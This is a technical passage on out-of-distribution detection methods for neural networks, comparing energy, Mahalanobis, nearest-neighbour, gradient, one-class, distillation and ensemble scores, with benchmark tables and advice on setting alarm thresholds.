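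When a network is confident, log MSP is close to zero, so the energy is almost exactly minus the largest logit. Summing over all the classes therefore adds very little on the overconfident predictions that motivated the score. For any input, the energy and minus the largest logit differ by at most log K, which is 2.3 for ten classes. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes negative energy as a smooth approximation of the largest logit.

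### The claim about density

Liu and colleagues argue for the score as follows. Define a density from the energy by

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z,

where Z is the integral of exp(−E(x)) over all possible inputs. Then log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z. Because Z is the same for every input, ranking inputs by energy is the same as ranking them by density, and nobody has to compute Z. They conclude that energy scores are "provably aligned with the density of inputs".

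The algebra is correct, but p(x) here is just the density that the formula defines. *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) repeats the argument more explicitly. It starts by saying that any density can be written in this form, then defines the energy using the classifier's logits. That definition doesn't tie p(x) to the process that generated the training photographs. The same argument would make almost any score appear to be aligned with a density.

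Only training could make the connection, and the usual loss can't. For an input with true class y, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −log p_y = −z_y − E(x)

Adding a constant c to every logit raises z_y by c and lowers E(x) by c, so the loss stays the same. The two outputs in the table differ in this way, with c = −7. Suppose (10, 0, 0) is a network's output for a photograph of a dog and (3, −7, −7) is its output for a house number. A second network could subtract 7 from every logit for the dog and add 7 to every logit for the house number. It would have the same class probabilities, accuracy and loss as the first, but the house number would now have the lower energy and so be scored as more familiar than the dog. Cross-entropy trains the network to estimate the probability of a label given the input, and puts no constraint on the probability of the input itself.

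Ranking inputs by energy also can't match ranking them by density in every coordinate system, because a change of coordinates can reorder the inputs' densities without changing their logits.

Liu and colleagues' results in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) suggest that density isn't what makes the score work. JEM is a classifier whose training also fits the density of the inputs, using the same formula for energy. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and house numbers as the unfamiliar one, JEM's likelihood reached an AUROC of only 0.67, compared with 0.89 for MSP on a JEM network and 0.91 for the energy of an ordinary classifier. In the paper's NeurIPS reviews, one reviewer asked how this could be, given that JEM's log-likelihood is just the negative energy shifted by a constant. Adding a constant doesn't change how inputs are ranked, so the difference must come from the networks.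 Another reviewer cited Ren and colleagues' finding that density models fail at this task, and asked whether a score aligned with density, as the paper claims energy is, would fail too.

### What training does to the energy

Even though the loss doesn't determine the energy, the process of training might still lower it on familiar inputs. The simplest case to check is a gradient step applied directly to the logits. With step size η, logit k changes by −η(pₖ − tₖ), where tₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The energy changes by −pₖ per unit change in logit k. Multiplying and adding up over the classes gives, for a small step,

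ΔE ≈ η (Σ pₖ² − p_y)

The energy therefore falls only if the true class has a probability above Σ pₖ².

| Logits | True class | Σ pₖ² | p_y | Change in energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | first | 0.51 | 0.67 | −0.15η |
| (2, 1, 0) | second | 0.51 | 0.24 | +0.27η |
| (10, 0, 0) | first | 0.9998 | 0.9999 | −0.0001η |
| (10, 0, 0) | second | 0.9998 | 0.00005 | +1.00η |

A training step raises the energy of a badly misclassified training example, even though that example is as familiar as any other. If the true labels occur as often as the network predicts, the average change is Σ p_y (Σ pₖ² − p_y), which is zero. Real training changes weights that all inputs share, so this result may not hold for a whole network, but it doesn't support the idea that each step on a familiar input lowers the energy around that input.

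The same gradient does suggest why the score works. The terms pₖ − tₖ add up to zero over the classes, so a gradient step on the logits doesn't change their average. Likewise, plain gradient descent doesn't change the sum of the last layer's weights over the classes. Weight decay, a common addition that shrinks all weights a little at each step, pulls this sum towards zero. *AUTO* (2023) gives a typical recipe for CIFAR networks, with 200 passes over the data and a weight decay of 0.0005, which should remove nearly all of the sum. The average logit then ends up close to zero for every input, familiar or not, which fixes the arbitrary constant that the loss leaves undetermined.

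In such a network (10, 0, 0) and (3, −7, −7) could not both occur, because their averages are 3.3 and −3.7. The energy then depends only on the gaps between logits, as MSP does, but it uses them differently. Take two outputs that both average zero:

| Logits | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 6, −14) | 0.88 | −8.1 |
| (4, −2, −2) | 0.995 | −4.0 |

MSP can rank a vague shape that weakly resembles one class as more familiar than a clear photograph of an animal that could be a cat or a dog. Energy ranks the photograph as more familiar because it reflects strong evidence for any class, even when two classes compete. This makes energy suited to detecting unfamiliar inputs but less suited to predicting errors, which would help explain why Averly and Chao found MSP better at detecting misclassified familiar images.

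Liu and colleagues' experiments with temperature fit this account. With a temperature T, the score is −T log Σ exp(zₖ/T), and they found that raising T from 1 towards 1,000 made detection worse. For large T, the score approaches −T log K minus the average logit, which would carry little information if training has made that average nearly the same for all inputs. They therefore recommend T = 1, so the temperature doesn't need tuning.

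Why unfamiliar inputs should produce weaker evidence is an empirical question. A plausible reason is that the network's features respond to patterns that were useful in training, and unfamiliar images contain fewer of them. But energy scoring can fail badly far from the training data. Liu and colleagues cite Hein and colleagues' theorem on overconfidence in that region as a reason to replace MSP, yet if the logits average zero, the largest logit also grows without limit in the theorem's construction. The energy then goes to minus infinity, and the detector treats the input as extremely familiar. Over an unbounded input space, Z would also be infinite, so the supposed density wouldn't exist.

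*Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) assumes a more favourable case, in which the familiar data form Gaussian clusters. It proves that the average energy scores of familiar and unfamiliar data differ by at most half the sum of the distances from the unfamiliar data's centre to the clusters' centres, measured relative to the clusters' spread. The difference shrinks to zero as the unfamiliar data move closer to the familiar data, so even in this case the score offers little help with near OOD inputs.

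### Results without retraining

Liu and colleagues tested the score on WideResNet, a standard image classifier, with six unfamiliar datasets. Four contain scenes (Places365, iSUN and two versions of LSUN), one contains close-ups of textures, and one, SVHN, contains house numbers. Each cell gives the MSP result followed by the energy result.

| Unfamiliar set | FPR95, CIFAR-10 familiar | AUROC, CIFAR-10 familiar | FPR95, CIFAR-100 familiar |
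|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 59.3 → 52.8 | 0.885 → 0.852 | 83.3 → 79.4 |
| SVHN | 48.5 → 35.6 | 0.919 → 0.910 | 84.6 → 85.8 |
| Places365 | 59.5 → 40.1 | 0.882 → 0.899 | 82.8 → 80.6 |
| LSUN, cropped | 30.8 → 8.3 | 0.957 → 0.984 | 66.5 → 35.3 |
| LSUN, resized | 52.2 → 27.6 | 0.914 → 0.942 | 82.4 → 79.5 |
| iSUN | 56.0 → 33.7 | 0.898 → 0.926 | 82.8 → 81.0 |
| Average | 51.04 → 33.01 | 0.909 → 0.919 | 80.41 → 73.60 |

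The headline result is that energy lowered the average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from MSP's 51.04% to 33.01%. The average AUROC rose by only about 0.01, and AUROC fell on textures and house numbers. FPR95 depends on the lowest-scoring familiar inputs. Under MSP, many of these are probably photographs that are ambiguous to the network, and energy would rank them higher. On textures, AUROC fell enough that MSP must have accepted fewer of them than energy did at some false-alarm rates above 5%. MSP might therefore be the better choice there for someone who can tolerate more false alarms.

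On CIFAR-100, the average FPR95 fell by about 7 points and the average AUROC rose from 0.755 to 0.796. Most of the improvement in FPR95 came from one dataset, the cropped LSUN scenes. Over the other five datasets, the average fell from 83.2% to 81.3%, so the detector still accepted about four in five unfamiliar images. When Liu and colleagues used SVHN as the familiar set, the average FPR95 fell from 22.5% to 13.8%.

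Energy also improved detection on text. *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) applied it to a dialogue system that recognises 150 kinds of request. Energy caught 68% of the requests that were none of these, compared with 41% for MSP. The F1 score, which also penalises false alarms, rose from 44.9 to 69.6. The best existing alternative in the paper reached 67.7, so MSP was an unusually weak baseline on this task.

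### Training with outliers

A more direct way to separate the scores is to show the network some unfamiliar inputs during training. In outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced, researchers collect a large, miscellaneous set of unlabelled outliers and train the classifier to give them equal probabilities for all K classes. The loss is

L_OE = −log p_y(x_in) − λ · (1/K) Σ log pₖ(x_out)

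The first term is the usual loss on familiar inputs. The second term, weighted by λ, is smallest when every class has probability 1/K. The detector then uses MSP as before. The outliers need not resemble the inputs the detector receives in use, but the method relies on the network applying what it learns from the outliers to those inputs.

Liu and colleagues' alternative, energy-bounded fine-tuning, acts on the energy instead of the probabilities. It adds two penalties to the usual loss, with a weight of 0.1:

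L_energy = mean of max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)² + mean of max(0, m_out − E(x_out))²

The first penalty applies to familiar inputs whose energy is above the margin m_in, and the second to outliers whose energy is below m_out. With m_in = −23 and m_out = −5, a familiar input at −20 gets a penalty of 3² = 9, and one at −25 gets none. An outlier at −8 also gets a penalty of 9, and one at −4 gets none. Adding a constant to all the logits can change these penalties but not the cross-entropy, so the loss now constrains the energy.

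The main text of the paper lists −3, −5 and −7 as candidates for m_in, but the names of the two margins appear to be swapped. The appendix gives the best values of m_in as −23 for CIFAR-10 and −27 for CIFAR-100, with m_out at −5 for both, so m_in is below m_out, as the loss requires. The mistake matters to anyone who copies the numbers. *AUTO* lists m_in = −7 and m_out = −25 as defaults. With those values, the CIFAR-10 photograph at −11.19 and the house number at −7.11 would both have zero loss, so the loss would do nothing to separate them. Energy levels also vary between networks. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on images of plant diseases, sets both margins from energies measured on the network before fine-tuning instead of using the published values.

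A single margin on the difference between the two energies would be simpler. Liu and colleagues tried this and found that the difference could settle while the energies themselves kept drifting. This is expected, because the penalty ignores shifts common to all inputs. Wu, Zeng and colleagues nevertheless used a single margin for dialogue requests, and their F1 score rose from 69.6 to 74.1 with only 100 unfamiliar requests in the training set.

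To compare their method with outlier exposure, Liu and colleagues took outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, after removing pictures that also appear in the CIFAR datasets. They fine-tuned networks with each method for ten passes over the same data.

| Familiar set | Measure | MSP, no outliers | Outlier exposure | Energy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FPR95 | 51.04 | 8.53 | 3.32 |
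| CIFAR-10 | Classification error | 5.16 | 5.32 | 4.87 |
| CIFAR-100 | FPR95 | 80.41 | 58.10 | 47.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classification error | 24.04 | 24.30 | 24.58 |

Outliers helped far more than the choice of score. The lead over outlier exposure comes from one fine-tuning run with one random seed, and it didn't survive a change of conditions. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, repeated the comparison with outliers from OpenImages, because the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images had withdrawn it over offensive pictures. These are their FPR95 figures with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set:

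| Unfamiliar set | MSP, no outliers | Outlier exposure | Energy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New OpenImages pictures | 63.7 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| SVHN | 47.9 | 9.6 | 10.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.4 | 54.1 | 65.6 |
| Average of seven sets, without OpenImages | 53.0 | 15.2 | 18.6 |

Outlier exposure now did slightly better, although it had a full training run while the energy method had only ten passes of fine-tuning. Energy fine-tuning nearly solved the problem for pictures like its training outliers. More worryingly, on CIFAR-100, whose photographs are close to the familiar ones, it did worse than a network trained without outliers. When the two CIFAR datasets were swapped, its FPR95 was 92.8%, compared with 80.6% without outliers, and its classification accuracy was almost 4 points lower.

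Bitterwolf and colleagues also worked out what the fine-tuned energy measures. Imagine a network flexible enough to minimise the loss separately at every input. Let q(x) be the probability that x came from the familiar data and not from the outliers. The penalties at x are then q(x)(E − m_in)² + (1 − q(x))(m_out − E)², and the energy that minimises them is an average of the two margins:

E*(x) = q(x) · m_in + (1 − q(x)) · m_out

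With margins of −23 and −5, an input that is equally likely to be familiar data or an outlier gets an energy of −14. Ranking inputs by energy therefore gives the same order as a classifier trained to tell familiar data from outliers, or as the likelihood ratio p_in(x)/p_out(x), with the outlier collection as p_out. In theory, the network can reach this energy without losing any classification accuracy, because adding a constant to all of an input's logits changes its energy but not its class probabilities, which depend only on the gaps between the logits. The fine-tuning relies on this freedom to shift the logits, which also undermines the claim that energy reflects the density of the data.

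At its own optimum, outlier exposure gives the score

q(x) · [max p(y|x) − 1/K] + 1/K,

where p(y|x) is the probability of class y for a familiar input. This mixes unfamiliarity with doubt about the label. Suppose q(x) = 0.9 but all ten classes are equally likely. Outlier exposure gives 0.1, the lowest possible score, while the energy is still close to the familiar margin. Bitterwolf and colleagues found the practical differences between such methods minor, with no clear best choice.

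Good outliers can be hard to find for medical or industrial images, and a large collection may contain familiar objects by accident. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) replaces real outliers with training images that have been transformed, for example by rotating them or reducing them to their edges. The network learns to give these a higher energy than the originals, and the theory assumes that the same training will also separate familiar inputs from truly unfamiliar ones by energy. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) handles mixed collections by computing the energy of each unlabelled image during training and sorting the images with two thresholds. Those selected as familiar join the classification training, and those selected as unfamiliar serve as outliers. Early sorting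 mistakes could therefore end up in the training data. Both papers present energy as a stand-in for the probability of the input, although Wu, Ye and colleagues acknowledge that densities from deep generative models are unreliable detectors.

### Changing the activations first

Other methods keep the trained weights fixed and change the activations, the outputs of the network's internal units. The logits are weighted sums of the activations in the last hidden layer, so changing those activations affects the energy. Three methods from 2021 to 2023 made this approach popular. ReAct caps every activation at a fixed limit. ASH removes most of the smaller activations for each input. One version of ASH also multiplies the rest by exp(r), where r is the sum of all the activations divided by the sum of those it keeps. SCALE multiplies all the activations by a similar factor and removes none.

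Suppose, for example, that the largest logit is the sum of three units' activations and the other logits are negligible. A familiar input activates all three units moderately, while an unfamiliar one activates a single unit strongly.

| Method | Energy of familiar input (2, 2, 2) | Energy of unfamiliar input (0, 0, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | −6 | −7 |
| ReAct, limit of 3 | −6 | −3 |
| ASH, keeping one activation | −40 | −19 |
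| SCALE, same factor | −121 | −19 |

Without a correction, the unfamiliar input wrongly looks more familiar. ReAct corrects this by capping the spike. For the other two methods, r is 3 for the familiar input and 1 for the unfamiliar one, so the familiar input gets a much larger boost. All three corrections assume that unfamiliar inputs have a few large activations, and they would favor an unfamiliar input that activated many units moderately. They also have no basis in the density argument. If energy were the log-density, there would be no reason to expect distorting the activations to improve it.

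Recent work mostly treats energy as one of several measurements of the logits. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that familiar and unfamiliar inputs often have similar average logits but differ in how the logits are distributed around that average. This result comes from a model trained on images with text, but it is what one would expect if the overall level of the logits carries little information. The paper's score, LogitGap, uses the margins between logits.

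Some classes get larger logits than others on familiar data, whatever the input shows. *TriScore* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting each class's average logit before computing the energy. Suppose those averages are (2, 0, 0). The outputs (5, 0, 0) and (0, 5, 0) have the same raw energy of −5.0, but after the correction the first has −3.1 and the second still has −5.0, because high logits are more usual for the first class. The correction is the same for every input, so it doesn't turn the energy into a density either. *TriScore* then combines the corrected energy with two other signals.

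*Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) computes an energy score for each pixel in an image, using a network that assigns every pixel a class. It combines this score with NECO, which is based on the geometry of the network's internal features, because an unfamiliar pixel may have unusual logits even when its features lie along the same main directions as those of familiar pixels. The two scores have different scales, so the method subtracts each score's mean on familiar images and divides by its standard deviation.

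## Scoring an input by feature distance or model disagreement

Distance scores and disagreement scores are common choices for monitoring policies because they work without the generative models that a likelihood ratio needs or the classifier logits that the energy score needs. A policy may have neither, since it might output a steering angle or the movements of a robot arm. Distance scores use the policy's hidden activations, and disagreement scores use extra networks, which anyone who has the policy's training data can train.

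### Mahalanobis distance

The activations of a network's last hidden layer form a feature vector, f(x). Similar inputs usually have similar feature vectors, so an input whose vector lies far from those of the training data is probably unfamiliar. Euclidean distance is a poor measure of this because the feature vectors of familiar inputs may vary a lot in one direction and hardly at all in another.

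Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, corrected for this with the Mahalanobis distance. They compute the mean feature vector μ_c of each class c, and one covariance matrix Σ that describes how feature vectors vary around their class means. The score is the (squared) distance to the nearest class, and a low value means the input is familiar:

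d(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Suppose a network has two features and a single class with mean (0, 0). Each feature has a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together.

| Feature vector | Plain distance from the mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| (1, −1) | 1.4 | 20 |

The second point is nearer in plain distance but much farther in Mahalanobis distance, because one of its features is high while the other is low, a combination that almost never occurs in familiar inputs.

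The score takes little memory or computation. For 1,000 classes and 1,024 features, the means and the matrix contain about two million numbers, or 8 MB, and the detector adds a few million multiplications to the network's normal forward pass. Computing the class means requires class labels, but a policy without classes can use a single mean.

Using the score amounts to assuming that each class forms a Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Lee and colleagues justify this by pointing out that such clouds lead to a softmax classifier. The logarithm of a class's density is, up to a constant,

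−½ f(x)ᵀΣ⁻¹f(x) + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹f(x) − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax and leaves a linear function of the features. But many other feature distributions also lead to a softmax, and the term that cancels is the one that grows fastest far from the data. A classifier's accuracy is therefore no evidence that the features of each class are Gaussian.

The paper's headline results also include two additions. One nudges each input in the direction that lowers its distance, which costs a backward pass through the network. The other takes a weighted sum of the distances at several layers, with weights fitted on validation samples. These are the results with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and SVHN house numbers as the unfamiliar one:

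| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.5% | 0.899 |
| ODIN (MSP after nudging the input) | 13.5% | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 45.5% | 0.939 |
| Mahalanobis with nudged input | 7.7% | 0.983 |
| Mahalanobis with several layers | 8.6% | 0.984 |
| Mahalanobis with both | 3.6% | 0.991 |

Without the additions, the score was clearly worse than ODIN. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) notes that researchers have since switched to the last hidden layer alone, so "Mahalanobis" in a paper today usually refers to something closer to the method in the third row than the one in the last.

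### Relative Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance adds up contributions from every direction in feature space, including those that carry no information about the class. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) examined this in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar photographs differed from the familiar ones in the 120 directions with the largest variance. They looked similar in the remaining directions, which still contributed much of the total distance.

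For example, suppose an unfamiliar input lies five standard deviations from the mean in one direction, which adds 25 to its distance. If there are 500 uninformative directions, each adds 1 on average, and their sum has a standard deviation of about 32, so the extra 25 is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

The fix is to fit one more Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring the labels, and subtract the distance d₀ to it:

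d_rel(x) = min over c of [d_c(x) − d₀(x)]

A low score again means a familiar input. In a direction where all classes have the same mean, the two Gaussians match and their contributions cancel. In a direction that separates the classes, the second Gaussian is much wider, so its contribution subtracts little. The score is a likelihood ratio in feature space, with the second Gaussian as the background model, because log [p_c(x)/p₀(x)] equals −½[d_c(x) − d₀(x)] plus a constant.

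| Familiar / unfamiliar | Network | Mahalanobis | Relative | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | trained from scratch | 0.749 | 0.810 | 0.801 |
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | pre-trained and fine-tuned | 0.944 | 0.931 | 0.923 |
| Known / new bacteria | trained from scratch | 0.531 | 0.690 | 0.665 |
| Known / new bacteria | pre-trained and fine-tuned | 0.559 | 0.720 | 0.720 |
| Known / other dialogue requests | pre-trained only | 0.755 | 0.920 | not applicable |
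| Known / other dialogue requests | pre-trained and fine-tuned | 0.979 | 0.976 | 0.970 |

The correction gives a much higher AUROC than the plain distance in some rows and no gain in others. Ren, Fort and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the uninformative features, so the correction has little effect. The gain over MSP, which needs no extra computation, is small in every row.

In the bacteria results, the plain distance's AUROC peaked at 0.66 early in training and then fell to 0.53, while the classifier's test accuracy rose from 82% to 86%. Selecting the network with the highest test accuracy would therefore have given a worse detector.

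The correction can miss an input that is extreme only in a direction the classes share, such as a direction that responds to overall brightness. The input is far from both Gaussians, so subtracting one distance from the other hides how unusual it is.

### Normalising the features

Mahalanobis distance works very well on some ImageNet networks and badly on others with similar accuracy. Müller and Hein traced this to variation in the length of the feature vectors. With 1,024 independent Gaussian features centred on zero, the length should vary by only about 2%, because so many random terms average out. On the networks where detection failed, the length varied far more, both within and between classes.

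Inputs with short feature vectors then got small distances whether they were familiar or not. Single-colour images, such as plain black ones, produce weak activations and therefore short vectors, so a detector could accept images that any person would reject. The distance failed 5 of 17 such synthetic tests on one network, 10 on another and 14 on a third.

Mahalanobis++ addresses this by dividing every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distance. All three networks then passed all 17 tests. Over 44 ImageNet networks and five unfamiliar datasets, the average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, while MSP and energy both averaged about 53%. Normalising also lowered the relative distance's average FPR95 from 41.8% to 38.9%. It made three networks slightly worse, two of which already had feature lengths close to those expected under a Gaussian.

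Müller and Hein attribute the improvement to a better Gaussian fit. That can't be the whole explanation, since *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* found that a Gaussian model of features detected unfamiliar images better after its fit was deliberately degraded. Normalising is still well worth doing in practice because it adds almost no computation and the average gain is large. However, the improved detector accepts about a third of the unfamiliar images.

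### Nearest neighbours

A detector can avoid the Gaussian assumption by comparing an input with individual training examples. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, use the distance to the k-th nearest one:

r_k(x) = ‖z(x) − z₍ₖ₎‖, where z(x) = f(x)/‖f(x)‖

Here z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest normalised feature vector in the training set, and a low score means the input resembles the training data. Using k = 50 instead of k = 1 prevents a single odd training image from making nearby inputs in feature space look familiar.

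The method needs no labels beyond those used to train the network, but it has to store every training vector. Storing 1,024 features for each of 1.28 million ImageNet images takes about 5 GB, compared with 8 MB for Mahalanobis. Sun and colleagues point out that approximate search takes milliseconds even among billions of images, although their experiments used exhaustive search.

On CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 was 29% for nearest neighbours and 38% for both Mahalanobis distance and the energy score. Across five unfamiliar datasets, FPR95 also varied less for nearest neighbours (19% to 48%) than for Mahalanobis distance (6% to 84%).

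This comparison changed both the distance measure and the normalisation, because the standard Mahalanobis score doesn't normalise the features. Müller and Hein's results suggest that normalisation matters a lot. On one of their networks, which used contrastive training to pull the features of same-class images together, FPR95 was 95.5% for plain Mahalanobis, 47.0% for nearest neighbours and 44.5% for normalised Mahalanobis. Across all 44 networks, nearest neighbours averaged 48.9%, worse than even plain Mahalanobis.

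Uneven density is a typical cause of errors in distance scores. If one class is varied and has few examples, its members lie far from their neighbours and cause false alarms, while an unfamiliar input near a dense class can go undetected.

### Gradients as features

The gradient of a network's output with respect to its weights can also serve as a feature vector. In a well-trained classifier, inputs from the same class tend to have similar gradients, so familiar gradients lie close to a subspace with about as many dimensions as there are classes. Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *GradPCA*, compute the mean gradient of each class and find the main directions in which these means differ. With ḡ as the overall mean gradient and P as the projection onto those directions, the score is

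s(x) = ‖P(g(x) − ḡ)‖ / ‖g(x) − ḡ‖

A high value means the input is familiar. If the subspace consists of the first two of three axes, a centred gradient of (3, 4, 0) scores 1, while (3, 0, 4) scores 0.6. The detector stores roughly one gradient vector per class and needs a backward pass for each input. Seleznova and colleagues still processed over 100 ImageNet images per second by using only some of the weights.

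An input is provably unfamiliar if its features fall outside the subspace that contains the features of familiar inputs. This test raises no false alarms, but it misses unfamiliar inputs whose features lie inside the subspace.

The comparison also tests whether pre-training changes which score works best. It uses two ImageNet classifiers, one pre-trained on a larger collection and the other trained only on ImageNet. The figures are AUROCs averaged over four unfamiliar datasets.

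| Score | Pre-trained on more data | Trained on ImageNet only |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.617 | 0.715 |
| Energy | 0.676 | 0.839 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.747 | 0.436 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.730 | 0.613 |
| GradPCA | 0.821 | 0.902 |

Distance scores beat the energy score on the pre-trained network but did much worse than it on the network without pre-training, where Mahalanobis distance was worse than chance. One sentence in the paper recommends distance scores for networks without pre-training, which contradicts its results. GradPCA did well on both networks, though DICE, which discards the less important weights, reached 0.917 on the one without pre-training.

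The pattern doesn't seem to hold generally. Müller and Hein tested an ordinary ResNet-50 and found an FPR95 of 49.5% for plain Mahalanobis and 95.9% for energy. Small differences in training can evidently reverse the ranking, so it is risky to choose a score based on results from someone else's network.

### Deep SVDD and reconstruction error

When there are no labels, one option is to train a network whose only job is to make distance meaningful. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, proposed Deep SVDD, which maps the training data close to a fixed centre c. Its simpler version minimises

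mean of ‖G(x) − c‖² + (λ/2) · (sum of squared weights)

The score is ‖G(x) − c‖², with low meaning familiar. The detector stores one network and one point, and costs one forward pass. A second version, which *One-Class Classification* (2021) also describes, learns a radius R and penalises only the training points outside it:

R² + (1/ν) · mean of max(0, ‖G(x) − c‖² − R²) + (λ/2) · (sum of squared weights)

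Setting ν to 0.05 allows at most 5% of the training data to fall outside the sphere, which is useful if some of that data may be faulty.

The loss has a trivial solution. As *Constrained Adaptive Projection with Pretrained Features for Anomaly Detection* (2021) explains, a network with all its weights at zero gives the same output for every input. If that output equals c, every distance to c is zero and the detector can't tell inputs apart. Leaving out bias terms and choosing a non-zero c rules out this solution but restricts the network's design. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) instead adds a penalty when the outputs in a batch vary too little.

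Even without a collapse, a sphere may fit the familiar data poorly. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) shows this data filling only part of the learned sphere, so an unfamiliar input could land in the empty part and be accepted as familiar.

Many diffusion-based detectors use reconstruction error, which also works with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input x and rebuilds it as x̂. The score is ‖x − x̂‖², and a low score suggests that the input is familiar. The method needs no labels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also describes variants in which the model fills in hidden parts of an image.

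As with diffusion models, the score fails when the network rebuilds unfamiliar inputs too well. For the two correlated features from before, an autoencoder could keep only the direction in which both rise together. It would rebuild (2, 2) perfectly and turn (1, −1) into (0, 0), correctly giving that point an error of 2. But it would also rebuild (20, 20) perfectly, even though that point is far from the training data, with a squared Mahalanobis distance of 421.

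### Random network distillation and ensembles

Random network distillation replaces reconstruction with an arbitrary prediction task. One network, g, has random weights that never change. A second network, h, learns to predict g's output on the training data, and the score is

‖h(x) − g(x)‖²

A low score means the input is familiar, because h was trained only on inputs like those in the training data. The method needs no labels, and at run time it requires one pass through each network. Both networks can be small, and they can take a policy's hidden activations as input instead of raw images, as in FIPER, a failure monitor for robots.

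Suppose g computes 3x₁ − 2x₂, and h is also linear and starts with both weights at zero. If x₂ is 0 in every training input, h learns 3x₁ and its weight for x₂ stays at zero. At (1, 2) it is off by 4, so the score is 16 and the detector can flag the input. But if x₂ varies even slightly in training, h can learn g exactly, and the score is then zero everywhere, including at x₂ = 1,000. Real networks don't generalise this perfectly, but the method still needs a predictor that learns the familiar data well and generalises badly beyond it. The method can also miss a small but important change, such as a different object in a robot's gripper, if the change barely affects the random network's output.

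An ensemble applies the idea of disagreement to the task itself. It consists of M networks trained from different random starting weights, and the score is the spread of their outputs around the average f̄:

u(x) = (1/M) · Σ ‖f_m(x) − f̄(x)‖²

A low u means the input is familiar. For example, if five steering networks output 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 degrees, u is 0.4. If they output −20, −5, 5, 10 and 30 degrees, u is 274.

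Averaging the probabilities from an ensemble of classifiers hides whether its members disagree or are each uncertain. Suppose two members classify a picture as a cat or a dog. If both give each class 50%, they agree that the picture is ambiguous. If one gives the cat 99% and the other gives the dog 99%, they strongly disagree, but the averaged probabilities are 50% in both cases. The entropy of the average minus the average entropy of the members distinguishes the two cases, since it is 0 in the first and about 0.64 nats in the second.

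Training and running M networks takes M times as much computation as one, which may be too slow for a large policy. The members also share their training data and usually their architecture, so they can make the same mistake with the same confidence. They can also disagree on a familiar input when a task has several good answers. If half the members steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the spread is large even though every member is correct.

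### Choosing a score

The choice of method usually depends more on what is available than on benchmark results. If only a classifier's outputs are available, energy is the obvious choice, and retraining with examples of the expected outliers can improve it. If hidden activations are available, normalised Mahalanobis distance is a good first method to try, with a single mean if there are no classes. Nearest neighbours suit data that form many irregular clusters, if there is enough memory. A likelihood ratio or random network distillation can work from the inputs alone. An ensemble makes most sense when the networks are small.

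| Score | Class labels | Logits | Hidden activations | Example outliers | Extra computing per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | no | no | no | useful for tuning | two generative models |
| Energy | only to train the classifier | yes | no | optional | almost none |
| Mahalanobis, normalised | yes, unless one mean is enough | no | yes | no | very little |
| Nearest neighbours | no | no | yes | no | a search through all stored training vectors |
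| GradPCA | yes | yes, with access to the weights | no | no | a backward pass |
| Deep SVDD or reconstruction error | no | no | no | no | one extra network |
| Random network distillation | no | no | optional | no | two networks, often small |
| Ensemble disagreement | only if the task uses them | outputs of every member | no | no | one pass per extra member |

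## Setting the threshold

A score only ranks inputs, so someone still has to decide how unfamiliar an input must look before the detector raises an alarm. Let a high score mean an unfamiliar input. (Scores that run the other way need a change of sign first.) The usual procedure is:

1. Set aside familiar data that played no part in training the network or fitting the detector.
2. Choose a tolerable false-alarm rate, such as 5%.
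3. Score the held-out data and put the threshold at the 95% quantile, which is the score that 5% of the data exceed.
4. Check the false-alarm rate on a second set of familiar data.

Training data is unsuitable for step 3 because a network usually fits its training examples more closely than new ones. A threshold based on training data would therefore flag more than 5% of new familiar inputs. With 1,000 inputs in each held-out set, the rate measured in step 4 will usually fall between 3% and 7% by chance alone. A rate of 10% suggests that the two sets differ or that some calibration data leaked into training.

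### Why most alarms can be false

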